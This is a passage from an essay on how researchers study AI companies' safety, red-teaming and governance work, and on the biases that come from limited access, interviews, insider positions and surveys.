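Workers also gain little from taking part in research. Companies mostly reward staff for shipping products, so an engineer who spends an hour with a researcher takes some legal risk and gets no credit. Even after building contacts in the industry, Scheuerman needed about a year to recruit for a single study.

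Working inside a company removes some of these obstacles but adds others. Scheuerman and a team of industry researchers wanted to study how content moderators react to the material they see. The company that controlled access to the moderators refused, partly because it feared that what it learned could make it legally liable. At a large technology company, colleagues asked its lawyers and data teams how to reach its data annotators, and learned that the annotators' contracts made this impossible. The nurses at the invented company might well have similar contracts, in which case no outsider could ask them why they disagreed.

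*Through the Praxis Lens*, a workshop text, attributes companies' secrecy to a competitive culture in which the first company to succeed takes everything. Universities compete too, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out that university red-teaming projects are also typically confidential until publication.

### How refusals can bias the results

A low response rate does not show which way the results are biased. Suppose 100 people test models at AI companies, and 40 of them have seen a manager suppress a finding. If 30 per cent of those 40 agree to an interview because they want to tell their story, and 10 per cent of the others agree, two thirds of the 18 interviewees will have seen it happen. If fear keeps the witnesses away and the two rates are reversed, only 18 per cent of the 22 interviewees will have seen it. The true share is 40 per cent, so the first study greatly overstates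 the problem and the second greatly understates it, even though their response rates are similar.

The likely direction of the bias also depends on the question. Company red teams can use private records of customer behavior, and Microsoft's red team consults outside specialists. The red-teaming interviews were mostly with PhD students, so they probably make testing look narrower than it is at the largest companies. They also contain little about managers pushing for a quick release, since few of the interviewees had such managers. The uplift interviews may similarly understate commercial pressure, because most of the experts worked at universities or independent institutes.

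Scheuerman suspects that the technology workers who take part tend to believe in sharing knowledge. Researchers were also easier to find than software engineers, who were less publicly visible. Interviews may therefore overrepresent people who think carefully about disclosure and underrepresent those who decide what a product does.

Lack of access has probably also influenced which methods researchers use. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people work and ask what they are doing.

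### Studying a closed institution from around its edges

Passi, Wu, Szymanski and Engdahl watched developers at work, but none did so inside a frontier company's safety team. METR's evaluators gained access to Anthropic, but they went to measure the pace of its research.

Anthropologists were studying closed institutions long before AI companies existed. In the late 1980s, Hugh Gusterson studied nuclear weapons scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, where secrecy rules kept him from observing most of their work. He instead got to know them outside the laboratory, and combined interviews and everyday contact with documents and news reports, a mixture he called polymorphous engagement. Researchers can learn a good deal this way about how scientists justify their work to themselves and their families, but not what they say when a test result looks wrong.

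Nick Seaver, an anthropologist who studied the makers of music recommendation software, took up Gusterson's approach and advised researchers to treat obstacles to access as evidence about the organisation. One of Scheuerman's contacts reported a colleague's rule of thumb that staff could discuss anything the company had published but should keep everything else abstract unless the researcher had signed an NDA. If staff follow this rule, a researcher without an NDA who asks about a published safety document will mostly be told what it already says.

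Interviews based on published work also have this weakness. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose this method to get fewer idealised answers, since it is harder for people to claim that they consulted doctors when their own paper describes labelling by students. But if a team dropped a test or never published it, the researcher has nothing to check their answers against.

### Off-the-record conversations

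The journalist Jasmine Sun has reached people at the frontier companies by promising not to identify them. In an interview recorded in June 2026, she told Qureshi about her "AI ethnographies", hour-long conversations with researchers at these companies. The researchers included friends, acquaintances and strangers. She asked them about their broad views on AI and how hopeful they were about it.

She asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. Most of the people she knew in the industry expected mass job losses within a few years. She also met influential people in the wider AI community who did not mind, or even preferred, a future in which AI systems made most of society's decisions, though she doubted that most people inside the companies shared this view.

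A press office would be unlikely to approve such answers, so the promise of secrecy probably made people more candid. But readers cannot check the quotations, and Qureshi's interview does not give the number of conversations or refusals. Sun chose her contacts partly through friendship, which could favour people who share her social world. She also asked about beliefs rather than particular decisions, and whether a researcher fears mass unemployment or is optimistic may not predict how carefully they write a safety test. Her conversations are therefore better evidence of the mood in which people make safety claims than of how they make them.

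### Reconstruction from records

Researchers can sometimes learn about decisions they could not observe, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan did for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in cold weather. The evening before, engineers at the company that built the boosters had argued against launching, but their managers overruled them.

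Vaughan traced the history of the seals using her own interviews and the documents and testimony collected by a presidential commission. Engineers had found damage to seals after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and they came to expect damage that had once alarmed them. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. On her account, the staff mostly followed their organisation's rules, and warnings could lose their effect without anyone hiding them.

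The archive was unusually complete because people had died and a commission had the authority to demand records. Most AI releases have no such archive. Records of disasters are also a biased sample of decisions. Suppose engineers raise a serious doubt before 20 of 100 launches, and two of those 20 end in disaster. A researcher who reads only about the two disasters will find an ignored warning each time and may conclude that such warnings nearly always come true, when 18 of the 20 did not. Vaughan partly avoided this problem because her records also covered earlier flights whose crews returned safely despite damaged seals. A historian of an AI accident would similarly need records of releases that went well.

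Some developers leave enough public traces for researchers to reconstruct their work even when there has been no accident. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) begins with an audit of the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that scores how attractive images are. The researchers found biases in the scores, and quote Seaver's remark that an audit cannot "explain conclusively how that disparate impact came about". They then used digital documents to work out how the developers made the program.

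This method, called trace ethnography, comes from Geiger and Ribes, who used Wikipedia's edit history to reconstruct how editors blocked a vandal. The method works well on Wikipedia because the site logs every change. A frontier company may have an equally detailed history of a system card, with every deleted sentence and marginal comment, but outsiders see only the published version.

### What people say and what they do

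Researchers who don't observe people at work most often interview them instead. Jerolmack and Khan distrust interview accounts because people act in particular situations and respond to others who are present, whereas in an interview they speak alone and in general terms. A tester may sincerely say that her team always reports disagreement, yet leave out a case late in the day when a manager is waiting.

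A study from the 1930s shows how wide the gap between what people say and what they do can be. The sociologist Richard LaPiere visited 251 hotels and restaurants around the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time of strong anti-Chinese prejudice. Only one turned them away. When he later wrote to ask the same businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90 per cent of those that replied said no. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the desk, so the study does not prove that individuals contradicted themselves. Research on AI companies has the same problem when a policy manager answers questions about what engineers do.

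In *Teaching and Learning Ethnography for Software Engineering Contexts*, Dittrich, Sharp and de Souza (2024) give two further reasons for caution. People leave out routine work because it seems irrelevant to the question, and they may not mention informal habits that their organisation disapproves of. For example, a tester might not think to mention that the team always reruns a failed test before recording it, even though this would lower the published failure rate.

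The sociologist Stephen Vaisey replied to Jerolmack and Khan that attitudes often do predict behaviour, and that researchers need several methods. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues offer another defence of interviews. An observer can see a red-teamer delete 100 prompts, but may have to ask why.

A case that Dittrich and colleagues describe supports both sides. Researchers studying a software company were surprised to find that a team had no documents describing the overall design of its product and did not want to write any. They learned this by watching the team, whose members might not have mentioned it. The researchers then interviewed people who worked on other products, and people on one project gave a reason. When a design document existed, programmers could consult it instead of talking to the designers, who then did not hear how the program was changing or where the design caused trouble.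 An observer who never asked could have blamed laziness for the missing documents. The reason might still be an excuse, but other researchers can test it by checking whether designers in teams with such documents know less about recent changes.

An interview is stronger evidence for some conclusions than for others. An interviewee who says "I was told to finish by Friday" gives fairly good evidence that they felt hurried, but weaker evidence that the hurry changed the result. Showing that would require the test records.

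### A governance officer who studied the job

Insiders avoid most of these difficulties because they already have access. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers, the first author, was also the start-up's AI governance officer, responsible for the work the paper examines. The company makes software that supports training and work in industry. None of its products was high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare for obligations that might come later.

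Jarvers condensed the relevant parts of the Act into 14 requirements. In November 2025 eight colleagues spent 90 minutes discussing how to meet them and charted the resulting plans by impact and effort. They already wanted some of what the law required, such as automatic logs, which the engineers needed to trace faults that customers described badly. The company already met other requirements, such as making clear to users that they were dealing with an AI system.

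The developers said technical documentation had "negligible" benefit beyond compliance. They also gave formal risk management a low rating because they thought it served auditors and added nothing to the checks they made while testing and reviewing code. Outsiders would depend on these records to find out what doubts a team had had.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos took several precautions against bias:

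- An outside researcher helped to run the workshop and kept separate notes on how the group behaved.
- Papakyriakopoulos, who had no connection with the company, met Jarvers every week and challenged claims that overstated the workshop's effects.
- Employees could attend without contributing data to the research, and the employer did not see individual survey answers.
- The company read the manuscript only to check for confidential information and did not edit the findings.

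These precautions go further than those of many outside studies, but Jarvers was still studying colleagues, and had the job of making governance work. With only eight participants, the survey also could not be fully anonymous. One participant wrote afterwards that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil". This may have been sincere, but a polite person might also say it to a colleague who had organised the session. The outside researcher could record what people said in the room, but could not tell whether they would have spoken differently to someone else.

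The outside checks were also partly tied to the project. The co-facilitator had advised on the research design, and Papakyriakopoulos was a co-author. Before the workshop, Jarvers set aside requirements that mainly concerned the company's leadership and went through the rest with the chief technology officer, so the developers had little opportunity to object to what their managers did. The paper states that the research did not conflict with the company's interests, but acknowledges in its position statement that Jarvers had a professional stake in the governance work succeeding there.

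Findings that go against this stake deserve more trust. Seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and resources, even after a session on the overlap between the law and good engineering. A governance officer had no obvious reason to invent that finding or the low opinion of documentation. The new logging system is also solid evidence, because people can check whether it runs. The change in attitudes is the weakest result, because the study had no comparison group and followed the work for only eight weeks.

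Passi was in a similar position, as an employee studying his own team, but his paper left out the two projects he had led. This meant he didn't have to judge his own decisions, but the paper also lacked the cases he knew best. Jarvers instead studied the project that was hardest to judge impartially.

Insiders also write about the field as a whole. Deng and eight colleagues reviewed 161 studies. Five of the nine worked at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published papers that met the review's criteria for inclusion. About a fifth of the studies had an author from industry. Such authors may get interviews more easily, but may also be slower to publish something that embarrasses their employer. The review's findings are not flattering to companies, though.

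### How an outsider's training can affect the findings

Outsiders have no employer in the industry to protect, but they bring their own ideas of what matters. Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who observed AI laboratories before her death in 1997, argued that their members "delete the social", meaning that they counted formal technical expertise as knowledge and left out what people know from working with each other. According to *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), Forsythe thought this habit had led medical AI systems to fail at useful diagnosis. The developers may have been unlikely to notice the omission because they shared the habit.

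The same training can also lead researchers to expect this omission everywhere. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues say their backgrounds influenced their questions and interpretation in the red-teaming study. One of the lead authors specialises in critical data studies, which examines the social processes behind datasets, and two co-authors work on online safety, particularly risks to young people. They asked who had defined harm and whether anyone had consulted outside experts. A security specialist interviewing the same 22 people might have spent the hour asking which attacks still worked.

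The choice of questions does not make the answers wrong. Any researcher who asked about outside experts, whatever their background, would have heard that none of the 22 had red-teamed with one. The claim that the search view comes from training in reinforcement learning depends more on interpretation, so readers can reasonably accept the count but doubt the explanation.

A critical researcher may also disagree with the people in the study about what knowledge is. In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder holds that all knowledge depends on who has it and their position. He therefore rejects a distinction that many of his participants accept, though he recognises that it is a social reality for them. Readers at least know his view and can check whether he reports his participants' view fairly. Dittrich and colleagues warn software researchers about the opposite bias. Engineers tend to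 see faults to repair, so they should put aside their ideas of how a team ought to work until they understand how it actually works.

### Barriers to research on people

In August 2026 Bo and colleagues published a paper on why AI safety and ethics researchers rarely study people. Of the 93 people they surveyed, 32 were technical researchers, 26 studied AI's place in society, 25 worked in governance and 10 in philosophy and related fields. About 71 per cent worked in academia, and 91 per cent lived in North America or Europe. Of the 17 people they interviewed, 14 were academics, two worked for non-profits and one in industry.

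The survey asked how much various barriers had affected their research on people, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

| Barrier | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 |
| Doubts about usefulness or robustness | 1.2 |
| Ethics approval | 1.0 |
| Effect on publication | 1.0 |
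| Effect on career | 0.9 |

By these ratings, practical problems hold researchers back more than a belief that studies of people are useless does. Time, funding and access to participants affected all the disciplines about equally. Compared with researchers who study AI's place in society, technical researchers were more troubled by uncertainty about methods (1.9 against 0.9) and by ethics approval (1.6 against 0.7). Both may become easier with practice, so a technical researcher could overcome them by working with someone who has run such studies.

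The participants wanted to do more of every kind of research on people, and they wanted to do fieldwork more than laboratory studies. One governance researcher warned that fieldwork depends on good partnerships and that a smaller study might take ten times as long. Many companies and non-profits also have no formal ethics review, which made this research harder for people who worked there. A manager at one non-profit got around this by funding university students to do the research.

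The sample probably affects these results. People who volunteered for interviews were probably already sympathetic to research on people. Bo and colleagues argue that technical and social researchers differ more than they do in the survey data, because sceptics were less likely to respond. That is plausible if most of the missing sceptics are technical researchers, but the survey cannot show whether they are.

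The low rating for career effects also needs careful interpretation, because nearly nine in ten participants were substantially or fully engaged in research. A student who gave up studying people after an adviser discouraged it, and then left the field, would not have received the survey. One student who stayed planned to "shoehorn in" the topics that mattered while making the PhD look like ordinary AI research.

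All the authors do research on people, so they may have been more inclined to ask why others avoid such research than whether those others are right to avoid it. They did report objections, including an interviewee's view that many trials of how people use AI are badly designed. They also warn against "human-washing", their term for adding a few human participants to make weak research look well founded.

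The survey had no separate question about confidentiality or refusals by companies, so it helps explain why few AI safety researchers attempt fieldwork, but not what happens to those who attempt it at a company.

### Ethnographic audit trails

Wu argues that most ethics audits start from general principles and examine a model after its developers have made the important choices. His ethnographic audit trails would record those choices as developers make them.

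Such a record would avoid the main weakness of interviews, which is that they depend on what people remember or care to admit. Researchers could also use it to explain changes that they could not explain from the final figures alone. Dittrich and colleagues describe a project whose code had suddenly changed in size. Researchers learned from field notes that the programmers had added a library of existing code. Similarly, a safety team's notes might show that its failure rate fell in the week the team changed the automated judge.

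The trail would be most useful when read alongside the published claim. Suppose an observer at the invented company records 40 doubts about the chatbot before its release. New tests settle 22 of them, and the system card mentions 8 of the rest. An outside reviewer with only the system card would see just those 8, but with the trail, the reviewer could also ask about the other 10. Some may have been trivial, and the team may have had good reasons to leave them out.

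Wu tried his approach only at the small foundation in Belgrade, so his study does not show that a frontier company would accept it. The refusal to let Scheuerman study content moderators suggests that some companies would rather not have certain things recorded. Their lawyers might object that a court could demand the observer's notes, and staff who knew this might share their doubts only in private messages or in the car park. The record would then be misleading, because a week with no recorded doubts could mean that the team had none or that it had stopped voicing them in front of the observer.

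The observer is also a source of bias. Wu wrote down the episodes he thought were ethically important, and an engineer in the same room might have recorded different ones. A company could test this cheaply by having two observers with different training follow the same team for a month and compare the doubts they recorded. Deciding who should employ the observers would be harder. An observer on the company's payroll has the same conflict of interest as Jarvers, while an outsider can lose access after an unwelcome report.

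A reasonable compromise would be for an outside body to employ the observer and keep the notes. The company could ask that body to withhold secret details but could not delete them, and the public would learn how many entries were withheld and why. METR's right to disclose Anthropic's redactions is a partial precedent. It applies to the finished evidence, and an audit trail would also cover the arguments staff had while producing it. One observer could follow a single claim from the first test to the final wording, but not everything at a frontier company.
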